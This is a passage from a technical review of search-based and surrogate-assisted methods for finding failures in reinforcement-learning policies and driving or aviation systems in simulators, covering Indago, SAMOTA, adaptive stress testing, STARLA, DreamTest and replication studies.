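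For example, a parking configuration might have target slot 20, heading 0.0, parked cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, and a start at (0, 0). Suppose the classifier predicts a failure probability of 0.30, with derivatives of +0.9 for the heading, −0.2 for the starting *x* and closer to zero for everything else. Indago increases the heading by a random amount, say 0.5, which turns the car to face the opposite way. If the derivative were constant, the prediction would rise to 0.75. But the derivative is reliable only for small changes, so Indago runs the classifier on the new configuration and might get 0.65. The hill climber accepts the change if no other neighbour scores higher.

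Saliency needs no simulations, whereas the elementary effects method in the supercharger study needed 180, because saliency uses the derivatives of the classifier's neural network, which are quick to calculate. It also gives a separate result for each configuration instead of one ranking for the whole space. However, it measures the classifier's sensitivity, which may differ from the policy's. If the log contains no failures that depend on a car in slot 5, the classifier may learn to ignore that slot, and saliency will rarely select it.

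### What Indago found

Biagiola and Tonella tested one policy for each of three tasks: parking, a walking humanoid robot and driving on a simulated track. They compared eight versions of Indago with random testing and with the method of Uesato and colleagues. For each task, every approach proposed 100 configurations, and they repeated this ten times. They ran each configuration ten times in the walking and driving simulators, for a total of 210,000 simulations across the three tasks. The table shows the average number of failing configurations per 100.

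| Search | Starting points | Changes chosen | Parking | Walking robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random candidates (Uesato and colleagues) | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | random | at random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | random | by saliency | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing | old failures | at random | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing | old failures | by saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 |
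| Genetic algorithm | random | at random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | random | by saliency | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | old failures | at random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Genetic algorithm | old failures | by saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing that uses old failures and saliency. They report that it found 50 percent more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, an average of about 9 against 6 over the three tasks. In parking, the two methods found the same number. The gain in driving plausibly comes from the rules for valid tracks, which must not cross themselves or turn too sharply. Few random tracks satisfy these rules, so changing an existing track produces valid candidates more efficiently.

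Saliency roughly doubled the number of failures found in parking and driving when the search started from old failures. From random starting points, the results were mixed, and in driving both searches did slightly worse with saliency. The genetic algorithm's high counts also call for caution, because a search that starts from old failures may just return them. In the parking task, rerunning the failures from the log exposed 31 failures, more than any version of Indago did.

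The method of Uesato and colleagues did no better than random testing on the walking robot, although it had saved many episodes on their own humanoid. The tasks and policies differ, but log size may also matter. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid predictor on 200,000 episodes, while the log for the walking robot had fewer than 7,000.

To measure how varied the failures were, Biagiola and Tonella clustered the failing configurations and, separately, the recorded movements of the car or robot. They then measured how many clusters each testing method reached and how evenly its failures were spread over them. On average, the recommended version's failures were 78 percent more diverse in their configurations than those of Uesato and colleagues' method, and 74 percent more diverse in the resulting behaviour.

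The genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures show why both measures are useful. The search found many different tracks on which the car failed in much the same way. The failures' configurations were spread almost evenly over the clusters, scoring 98 percent, but their behaviour scored only 13 percent. For comparison, 42 failures split 41 to 1 between two clusters would score 16 percent.

To check that the failing configurations were solvable, Biagiola and Tonella also continued training each policy on the failures that the methods had found. In every case, the policy learned to handle them.

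A second experiment used policies trained in easier environments, where the logs provided less useful data. With the early episodes removed, the parking log had only 17 failures and the driving log 13. The walking robot's log had 318, but the final policy failed in hardly any of them when they were rerun. In this experiment, Indago replaced the classifier with a regressor, which predicts a graded score and can therefore also learn from near-failures. For driving, the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. Using hill climbing from random starts, the regressor found 10 driving failures per 100 configurations and the classifier found 3. For the walking robot, where the score measured how close the body came to falling, the regressor found 12 and the classifier 3. In parking, where the score was only the length of the episode, both found 3.

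### INDAGO-Nexus: searching for different failures

The configurations Indago finds are diverse because its starting points vary; its objective function rewards only a high predicted chance of failure. Bartlett and colleagues added diversity as a second objective in INDAGO-Nexus. Their search keeps an archive of the configurations it has chosen and looks for new ones that have a high predicted chance of failure and are far from those in the archive. Like Indago, it starts from old failures and uses saliency.

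The two objectives often conflict. Suppose the search has found three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted failure probability | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.8 |

No candidate beats another on both objectives. INDAGO-Nexus can choose A, which has the highest predicted probability of failure, or the knee point, where a small gain in one objective would require a large loss in the other. The knee point here is B, because moving to A would gain 0.1 in predicted probability and lose 0.6 in distance. When the search stops improving, INDAGO-Nexus adds the chosen candidate to the archive and starts again.

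Bartlett and colleagues compared a knee-point version with Indago's genetic algorithm in 50 runs per task. They counted failures as distinct if the resulting movements fell into different clusters.

In the parking experiment, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 distinct failures, compared with 5 for Indago, but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). This makes INDAGO-Nexus the better choice for a tester who wants to find different weaknesses.

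In the driving task, the median number of distinct failures rose from 3 to 5.5, although the number varied widely between runs. Choosing the knee point helped little. Versions that chose the highest failure prediction found 6 failures, slightly more than the 5 to 5.5 found by the knee-point versions.

On the walking robot task, each tool found only one distinct failure, and INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total (1 against 2). Two of the eight INDAGO-Nexus settings have no reported result for this task. Searching for diverse failures can do little when the classifier leads the search to so few.

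INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure sooner than Indago, by 18 percent in parking, 36 percent for the walking robot and 67 percent in driving. However, Indago's times hardly varied between runs and were almost identical for parking and the walking robot, as one would expect if a fixed time limit determined them. Part of the difference may therefore come from INDAGO-Nexus's rule for ending a stalled search early.

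The choice of baseline also favoured INDAGO-Nexus. Bartlett and colleagues chose the genetic algorithm because it had found the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing for its greater diversity. It is not known how INDAGO-Nexus compares with the hill-climbing version.

Xu and colleagues later ran INDAGO-Nexus on the parking task and counted only failing configurations that were not already in the log. It found 5.7 in 50 tests, about the same as Indago's genetic algorithm with one classifier (5.4) and far more than random testing (0.5). When the genetic algorithm used the average prediction of ten classifiers, it found 11.2. This count does not measure how different the failures are, but the result suggests that more reliable predictions can matter as much as a better search.

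### SAMOTA: several safety requirements at once

A driving system has to meet several requirements, and a scenario that makes it hit a pedestrian may not make it run a red light. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents SAMOTA, which searches simultaneously for violations of each requirement. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand tested it in the CARLA simulator on Pylot, a driving system built from several neural networks. A configuration sets the road, the other vehicles, the number of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. Each simulation takes 5 to 10 minutes.

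The six requirements are to stay in the centre of the lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, obey traffic rules and arrive on time. Each has a graded score for how badly a scenario violates it. SAMOTA doesn't use a training log, so its surrogates learn these scores from the simulations it runs during the search:

1. Simulate a few varied scenarios to start with.
2. For each requirement that no test has violated yet, train a global surrogate on all results so far. Search these surrogates with a genetic algorithm. For each requirement, simulate the scenario with the worst predicted score and the scenario with the most uncertain prediction.
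3. For each remaining requirement, take the 20 percent of tests that came closest to a violation and group neighbouring ones into clusters. Train a local surrogate for each cluster, search it, and simulate the best scenario it predicts.
4. Add the new results to the data and repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

The global surrogate combines three models: a Gaussian process, a polynomial and a radial basis function network (a small neural network whose units respond to nearby inputs). Models with smaller training errors get larger weights. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If the models then predict scores of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.50 for a scenario, the combined prediction is about 0.62. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, here 0.20. Simulating the most uncertain scenarios can help SAMOTA correct its surrogates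 where their predictions differ most, including places where they wrongly predict safety.

The local surrogates are separate models, each fitted to one cluster of the most dangerous tests found so far. Those tests may lie in several separate regions, and one simple model fitted to all of them can blur the regions together. In a separate experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues found significantly more severe violations with a model per cluster than with a single model, for all three types of model they used.

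They then gave SAMOTA two hours per run and compared it with random testing and with MOSA and FITEST, two many-objective searches that simulate every candidate. Over 20 runs, SAMOTA violated significantly more requirements than any of the other three. A randomly chosen SAMOTA run did better than a randomly chosen MOSA run about three times out of four, with ties counted as half. MOSA and FITEST were not significantly better than random testing, because they completed only about five generations per run. SAMOTA completed more than 800, nearly all on surrogates.

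SAMOTA needs time to collect training data, so when it started without earlier test results, it was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes. With 587 earlier results, it was ahead of the other methods throughout, but after 80 minutes it did no better than when it started without them. Running 587 simulations one after another at five minutes each would take about two days, so using earlier results is worthwhile only if they already exist.

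The study covers one driving system in one simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues expect similar benefits for other systems with many requirements and slow simulations, but would need more experiments to confirm this.

### What the surrogates see and what they miss

| Method | Learns from | Predicts | Retrained during search | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | training log, with the version of the policy | chance of failure | no | failures unlike those of earlier versions |
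| Indago | training log | chance of failure, or a graded score | no | the same, and failures far from its starting points |
| INDAGO-Nexus | training log | chance of failure | no | different behaviours that arise from similar configurations |
| SAMOTA | simulations run during the search | degree of violation for each requirement | yes | narrow failure regions between simulated scenarios |

A training log reduces the data a tester must collect to build the surrogate, but only if the developers recorded every configuration and will share the log. A tester who receives a finished policy from a supplier may have no log and would then have to collect data as SAMOTA does.

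Of the 14 surrogate-assisted testing techniques that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, 12 improve the surrogate automatically as results come in, and none uses a fixed one. By contrast, the three methods that learn from a training log do not feed new test results back into the predictor, so if the predictor gives a harmless region a high score, the search may return there repeatedly. A tester could fix this by adding each result to the training data, although a few new results would have little influence among thousands of old ones unless they got extra weight.

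Retraining cannot help with failure regions that no test reaches, but the predictor for Uesato and colleagues' humanoid task has a partial safeguard. It compares a new pose with the 32 most similar poses in the log, and if none of them is close, the predicted failure probability moves towards 0.5. Because the policy fails only once in 110,000 episodes, this places unfamiliar poses near the top of the ranking, so they get tested. INDAGO-Nexus's distance objective and SAMOTA's tests of uncertain scenarios also lead the search into unfamiliar regions, but Indago has no comparable mechanism.

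Xu and colleagues measured how well such surrogates rank configurations on Indago's three tasks, after running the configurations again with the final policy. Their score averages precision over the whole ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate, which was 0.014 for parking, 0.066 for the walking robot and 0.128 for driving. Indago's classifier scored 0.061, 0.149 and 0.235 on these tasks. The model types used in SAMOTA did somewhat worse in parking, but the polynomial model reached 0.177 for the walking robot and 0.304 for driving. All these scores are better than chance, but the models are still far from reliably predicting where the policy fails.

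One reason may be that these surrogates use little of each episode. The log can also contain every observation, action and reward, but Indago's classifier reduces the episode to a pass or a fail. A car that parks smoothly and one that misses a neighbouring car by a centimetre both count as a pass. The regressor's graded score keeps some of this information, but someone has to choose a suitable score for each task.

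Predicting failure from the configuration also requires a short configuration. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes tests that change the environment while the car drives, with up to 2,500 actions in one test. The study leaves SAMOTA out of its comparison on the grounds that accurate surrogates are unrealistic for inputs of that length.

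## Simulator experiments that search or model the steps of an episode

Many failures depend on what happens after an episode has started. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a car approaching a crossing as a pedestrian steps onto the road. Whether they collide may depend on when the pedestrian speeds up or turns back, which the starting positions do not determine. At each step the pedestrian can accelerate in one of four directions or not at all, so 20 steps allow 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. Corso and Kochenderfer argue that a predictor based only on initial conditions, like Uesato and colleagues' predictor, does not apply to such problems. At best it could estimate how often a given start ends in a collision, but not which movements cause it.

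A testing method can use the beginning of an episode as well as its configuration. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a surrogate that predicts the chance of failure from the first *m* states and learns from new results during testing. Other methods search or model the whole episode.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to attack a fixed system under test. A separate learner chooses the disturbances in the system's environment at every step, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles.

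Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. No car can avoid an oncoming vehicle that swerves into its lane at the last moment. The learner therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, which requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the episode ends in a failure;
- a penalty of −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* measures how far the episode was from failing;
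- log *p*(*x* | *s*) for every other step, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner earns more reward for a likelier sequence. In Corso and Kochenderfer's crossing, the pedestrian accelerates in each direction with probability 0.01 and keeps a steady velocity with probability 0.96. Over 20 steps, a collision that requires two accelerations has a probability of 0.01² × 0.96¹⁸, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while one that requires five has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The natural logarithms are −9.9 and −23.6, so the first collision earns more reward.

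Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their learner picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step instead of setting the disturbance directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same episode, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

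The learner chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. At each branching point, it follows the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average reward after choosing that seed, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the branching point and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. From time to time the search adds a new seed, finishes the episode at random and updates the averages along the path.

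The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In the two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters started in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the search then looked for the most harmful pilot behaviour, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed it.

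Several of the failures were caused by timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the system's advice and the pilot's response, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Some other failures required behaviour that real pilots rarely show, such as first manoeuvring against the advice. The most likely failure found in a simulator is realistic only if the probability model is, and Lee and colleagues note that their simulator leaves out the early warnings that make sudden manoeuvres less likely.

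The method can also compare two systems by running them in parallel and rewarding the search for failures that occur in only one. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison in both directions, with 2,700 encounters for each. They found near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X from 10 starting situations, and only with its predecessor, TCAS, from 22.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied adaptive stress testing to a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. In 400 runs from random starting positions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The search disturbed the images instead. Each image has 128 pixels, too many to search separately at every step, so a verification program calculated the change that would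 alter the steering most. The search chose only the size and direction of that change.

The search found no failure with pixel changes of up to 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1. It found changes of 0.028 that moved the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre in 26 steps, and changes of 0.04 that did so in 11. However, the probability model uses only the size of a change, so it gives the most harmful pattern the same probability as any other pattern of that size.

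The search also doesn't always find the most likely failure. With changes of up to 0.035 and only two options per step, it found a failure after 21 steps. When Julian and colleagues gave it six options, including the original two, it found a much less likely failure that took 46 steps. A better learning algorithm may help, since deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently, in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

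### Starting the policy close to danger

A tester can also start the policy in a difficult state and let it continue from there. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, do this for policies that play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* They first solve the level without the policy, using a depth-first search that tries one action after another and goes back a step whenever it reaches an unsafe state. If every action from a state leads to an unsafe one, the search goes back further. The sequence of actions that reaches the goal forms a reference run.

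The search also finds boundary states, which are states on the reference run where one action lets the run continue safely and another makes failure unavoidable. At the edge of a pit, for example, Mario can jump, or he can run on and fall. If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action to observe all its possible results. To be 90 percent confident of observing a result that has a probability of 0.1, it has to repeat the action log(0.1)/log(0.9), or about 22, times.

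A test replays the reference actions up to a boundary state and then gives the policy control for 40 steps. Other tests give it control slightly earlier or later. A third set goes back *k* steps from the boundary state and runs every possible sequence of *k* actions before giving the policy control. With two available actions and *k* = 2, this set has four tests per boundary state.

The reference run continued safely from each boundary state, so failures from those states were avoidable. This is less certain for the action combinations, because some of them may make failure unavoidable before the policy takes over.

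In the basic boundary tests, a policy with a large set of actions failed about 38 percent of the time, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 percent of the time. Handing control to the policy slightly earlier or later exposed failures at two boundary states where the basic tests had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the policies took several days on a computing cluster.

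These percentages do not measure how often the policies fail in normal play, because a policy may never enter some of the boundary states by itself. All the boundary states lie along a single reference run, so Tappler and colleagues used fuzzing, which repeatedly alters earlier tests and keeps the promising ones, to reach more varied situations. A genetic algorithm changed the reference actions and favoured sequences that earned high rewards or reached new states. They compared the policies' rewards with those of the altered runs, and also used these runs to put the policies into unfamiliar states. When the policies took over early in the level, only the well-trained policy with two moves earned more than the altered runs.

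### Recombining recorded episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, a genetic algorithm that works on whole episodes. It joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the two were in similar states.

STARLA compares states by the policy's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for each action. It divides each Q-value by a constant *d* and rounds up. States with the same rounded values for every action belong to the same abstract state. With *d* = 1, states with Q-values of (12.3, 11.6) and (12.8, 11.9) both become (13, 12), while a state with (12.3, 10.9) becomes (13, 11).

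STARLA's search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions the policy scored only slightly above the alternatives. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the chance of failure from the abstract states in the episode, regardless of their order. STARLA also occasionally changes a state slightly and runs the policy from there.

A recombined episode is only a proposal, so STARLA runs the best ones at the end. If the policy chooses a different action from the proposed one, STARLA replaces the policy's current observation with the one from the proposal. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. The substituted observations were usually similar to the real ones, but some failures may depend on the substitution.

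Zolfagharian and colleagues tested policies for two simple tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. In Mountain Car, a weak car must build up enough momentum to climb the hill on its right without crossing the border on its left. The table compares STARLA with random testing, with and without counting the random episodes STARLA needs to start.

| Task | Starting episodes counted | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
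|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | no | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | no | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11 and 32 percent more failures. But the policies failed in about 33 percent of random Cart-Pole episodes and 13 percent of random Mountain Car episodes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well STARLA works on policies that rarely fail. The random forest also must be trained on examples of failure, and 733 of its 2,111 Cart-Pole training episodes were failures.

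With a suitable value of *d*, the random forest reached a precision and recall of 97 percent for Cart-Pole and 99 percent for Mountain Car. It scored much higher than the surrogates in the previous section because its task is easier. Its input includes states from late in the episode, when a failure may already be under way. In one rule that Zolfagharian and colleagues extracted from the search results, a cart close to the right edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right is an important sign of failure.

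### DreamTest: imagining an episode before running it

To choose a test before running any of it, a tester needs a prediction based only on the configuration. Xu and colleagues' surrogate, DreamTest, makes this prediction by predicting the episode step by step with a world model, a neural network that learns how an environment changes in response to actions. The world model learns from the observations, actions and rewards recorded at each step in the training log.

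For a new configuration, DreamTest works as follows:

1. Calculate a hidden state, the network's internal summary of the situation, from the configuration.
2. Predict the policy's next action by imitating the actions in the log. The real policy does not run.
3. Predict the next hidden state from the current one, the action and the configuration. This step includes some randomness, so the same start can lead to different imagined episodes.
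4. Predict the probability that the episode ends at this step, and the probability that it is a failure if it does.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a maximum length.

The network receives the configuration at every step so that a bend in the road, for example, still influences the prediction when the imagined car reaches it. In training, the network also predicts observations and rewards, with the logged values as targets. It learns to predict failure only from the last step of each logged episode, because a later crash does not mean that every earlier state was a failure.

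The score weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode ends at that step. Let *d*ₜ be the predicted probability of ending at step *t*, and *y*ₜ the failure prediction. The chance of continuing past step *t* is

*S*ₜ = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) ⋯ (1 − *d*ₜ), with *S*₀ = 1,

and the score is

Σ *S*ₜ₋₁ · *d*ₜ · *y*ₜ.

Any probability left over when the imagined episode stops goes to its last step. In this invented example, a car passes close to another and then parks:

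| Step | Chance of reaching the step | Chance of ending there, *d*ₜ | Weight | Failure prediction, *y*ₜ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets off | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2: passes close to a parked car | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 3: reaches the slot | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 0.254 |

The weight of step 3 is 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 plus the leftover 0.072, which totals 0.72. The score of 0.254 reflects a risky moment that the car will probably survive. Using the highest single prediction, 0.9, would make a crash look almost certain. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes. It uses the average only to rank configurations, because the training data contain extra copies of failures and the score may not match the real failure rate.

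### How well DreamTest predicts and finds failures

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on Indago's three tasks (parking, humanoid walking and driving). They first measured how well it ranks configurations. They used the same precision score (the area under the precision–recall curve) and the same reruns with the final policy as for the surrogates in the previous section. The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

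| Task | Failure rate (score of a random ranking) | Best configuration-only surrogate | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Walking robot | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

DreamTest predicts failures much better than chance, but still poorly. Of the parking configurations that it ranks as high as a typical failure, about seven in eight pass the test. For the walking robot, the difference from the best configuration-only surrogate is not statistically significant.

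DreamTest also had the highest average score on five sets of unfamiliar configurations. Its lead over the best alternative was largest for parking starts outside the usual range, where it scored 0.203 and the alternative scored 0.083. For target slots missing from the training data, the scores were 0.067 and 0.058, not a significant difference. In that set, DreamTest ranked a failing configuration above a passing one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

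In the search experiment, Xu and colleagues had each method propose 50 configurations for the simulator, and they repeated this ten times. They counted only failures that were not already in the log. The search was either Indago's hill climber, Indago's genetic algorithm, or a ranking of 3,000 random candidates. The table shows the best combination of surrogate and search for each task. Each surrogate prediction is the average from ten separately trained models.

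| Task | DreamTest, new failures in 50 runs | Best rival, new failures in 50 runs | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (genetic algorithm) | 0.019 |
| Walking robot | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 0.10 |
| Driving | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (ranking) | 0.005 |

The advantage is clear in parking and driving, but the difference for the walking robot could be due to chance. With a single model instead of ten, DreamTest's best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7.

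A search runs only a few configurations from the top of the ranking, so it can succeed in more than a quarter of its parking tests even though the ranking is poor overall.

The choice of search algorithm matters as much as the choice of surrogate. In driving, DreamTest found 12.2 new failures with ranking but only 3.8 with the genetic algorithm, because the genetic algorithm kept returning to failures in the log. Indago's regressor found 6.7 with the same genetic algorithm. DreamTest's failures fell into an average of 4.8 groups of similar behaviour with ranking and 1.1 with the genetic algorithm. A tester who doesn't know which search suits a new task could start with ranking, where DreamTest beat every other surrogate on all three tasks.

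### When imagining the episode helps

Xu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of DreamTest to find out which ones matter. They evaluated these variants using the results recorded during training, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Variant | Parking | Walking robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
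| First half of the episode only | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Highest failure prediction as the score | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |

The variant without an imagined episode keeps the trained network but predicts failure directly from its representation of the configuration. For the walking robot, this works about as well as the full method because the configuration already contains the joint positions and velocities, which largely determine whether the robot will fall. In driving, where the result depends on how the policy handles successive bends, the score drops by more than half.

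Some of that drop may occur because the replacement is a simple linear classifier. In driving, it scores 0.177, below the 0.213 of Indago's classifier, which uses no per-step data. In parking, the linear classifier scores 0.121 and Indago's scores 0.074, so learning from individual steps helps even without modeling how the episode unfolds.

With only half an imagined episode, the walking robot's score falls to 0.115, below the 0.205 from predicting without any imagined episode. This is probably because the network learned to predict failure only at the end of an episode, so its predictions halfway through are unreliable. The drop is not evidence that the robot's later steps contain important information.

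Imagined episodes can be useful even when they are inaccurate. After 30 steps of driving, the predicted observations were off by an average of 0.55 standard units, only slightly better than the 0.60 from always predicting the average training episode. The imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. Such errors lower the scores but can still leave the configurations in the same order.

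Averaging several imagined episodes helps because the same start can turn out well or badly, but a small sample may still miss a rare bad outcome. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in video world models, which generate the camera images a robot would record after a given series of actions. These models turn random noise into a video, and StressDream adjusts the noise until the video shows a specified event, such as a spill or a collision. It keeps the noise statistically typical so that the video remains plausible. The method is similar to adaptive stress testing but searches inside a learned model instead of a simulator. StressDream raised the share of bad outcomes detected from 54 to 94 percent. That figure does not count false alarms, so a tester would still have to confirm each failure.

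### Computing cost

One DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train for parking or the walking robot and about an hour for driving, while Indago's classifier takes less than 10 minutes. Training ten DreamTest models one after another takes over three hours for parking and about ten hours for driving. Scoring and ranking 3,000 configurations takes about 30 seconds, whereas simulating them all at 20 seconds each would take almost 17 hours.

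With ranking, a complete search takes 2 to 30 minutes, including the 50 simulator runs. Hill climbing takes 30 to 60 minutes for parking and the walking robot. It takes 30 to 40 hours for driving because many changes to a road make it invalid.

Xu and colleagues count failures per simulator run, not per hour. A tester could run 600 simulations of 20 seconds each in the 200 minutes it takes to train ten parking models. Random testing found 0.5 failures in 50 runs, so 600 runs would reveal about six, fewer than the 14.5 that DreamTest found. If each simulation took two seconds, the tester could run 6,000 and find about 60 failures. DreamTest is therefore most useful when simulations are slow or when a tester can reuse the trained models for many searches.

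## Replications and head-to-head comparisons of testing methods

Other testing methods can change rank too, depending on whether a tester counts failures per simulator run or per hour. Most of the gains reported so far come from the people who designed the method, who also chose the systems and measures. A few studies have since rerun methods on other systems, repaired their code or compared several methods under the same budget.

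### Surrogate-assisted testing on a second system

In their 2023 review, Nejati and colleagues classified 14 surrogate-assisted techniques, four of them their own. The surrogate predicts scores in eight techniques, guides where the search generates tests in three, and selects individual tests to run in the other three. None of the ten papers by other researchers had tried to replicate the four, so Nejati and colleagues repeated two of them, ARIsTEO and the 2018 driver-assistance study with the retrained decision tree.

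The 2018 method, NSGAII-DT, marks critical regions with a decision tree and searches them with NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective genetic algorithm. The baseline is NSGA-II without the tree. The original study tested an emergency braking system, and the replication, by different researchers, tested a valet-parking system with the three-number configurations described in the first section. Each search had enough time for at least 1,000 simulations, 24 hours for the braking system and five hours for the parking system.

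| Study | System | Time per simulation | Distinct failures without the tree | Distinct failures with the tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | emergency braking | 72 s | 411 | 731 | 1.8 |
| Replication | valet parking | 19 s | 639 | 1,733 | 2.7 |

The main gain therefore appeared again with a different system, scores and failure thresholds, although both studies used the same simulator and a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. Other results replicated less well. In the original study, the decision tree gave a much better spread of trade-offs between the scores, but in the replication the spread was almost the same with and without it. Nejati and colleagues now doubt this measure, because its value depends on how many tests a set contains, and NSGAII-DT lets that number vary.

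The failure counts could also include near-duplicates, because two failures counted as distinct if they differed in any input value. For example, starting the pedestrian a fraction of a second later could count as a new failure. NSGAII-DT concentrates on regions where failures are dense, so it has many chances to collect these near-duplicates. The ratio of 2.7 is therefore good evidence that NSGAII-DT produces failing tests faster, but much weaker evidence that it finds more kinds of failure.

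ARIsTEO's results come from a yearly competition in which tools search public Simulink models for violations of requirements. Its developers entered it in 2020, 2021 and 2022, with up to 300 simulations per trial. Results for most requirements changed little from year to year, but mistakes in the set-up caused some of the largest changes. In 2020, the team subtracted two outputs in the wrong order when writing a requirement for a model of cars chasing each other. The first simulation violated this incorrect requirement in all 50 trials. With the correct version, ARIsTEO found no violation in 50 trials in 2021 or in ten trials in 2022. For a fuel-control requirement, it found a violation in every trial for two years, but the team had used the wrong input range in the first year and put the input values in the wrong order in the second. After the team fixed both mistakes, ARIsTEO found no violation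 of that requirement in any trial.

These mistakes all made the tool look more successful than it was, and they were found because the team had to repeat the work. Even the team had difficulty repeating it. In 2021 they worked out which old version of a software library one group of requirements needed, but they did not record it properly and had to work it out again in 2022.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

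The most thorough replication so far is of MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for learned policies that Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2021. It keeps promising configurations in a pool and needs only the states and total reward of each episode, not access to the policy's network.

1. Fill the pool with random configurations. Run each one twice, the second time with a small random change Δ, and calculate its sensitivity |*r* − *r*′| / ‖Δ‖, where *r* and *r*′ are the two total rewards.
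2. Choose a configuration from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, change it slightly and run it.
3. If the episode fails, record the failure. Otherwise, add the new configuration to the pool if its reward is lower than before the change, or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states.
4. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

If the pool held three configurations with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, MDPFuzz would choose them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time.

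The check for unfamiliar states is called coverage guidance. MDPFuzz estimates how common a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, … is from the density

*p*(*s*₀) · ∏ *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ).

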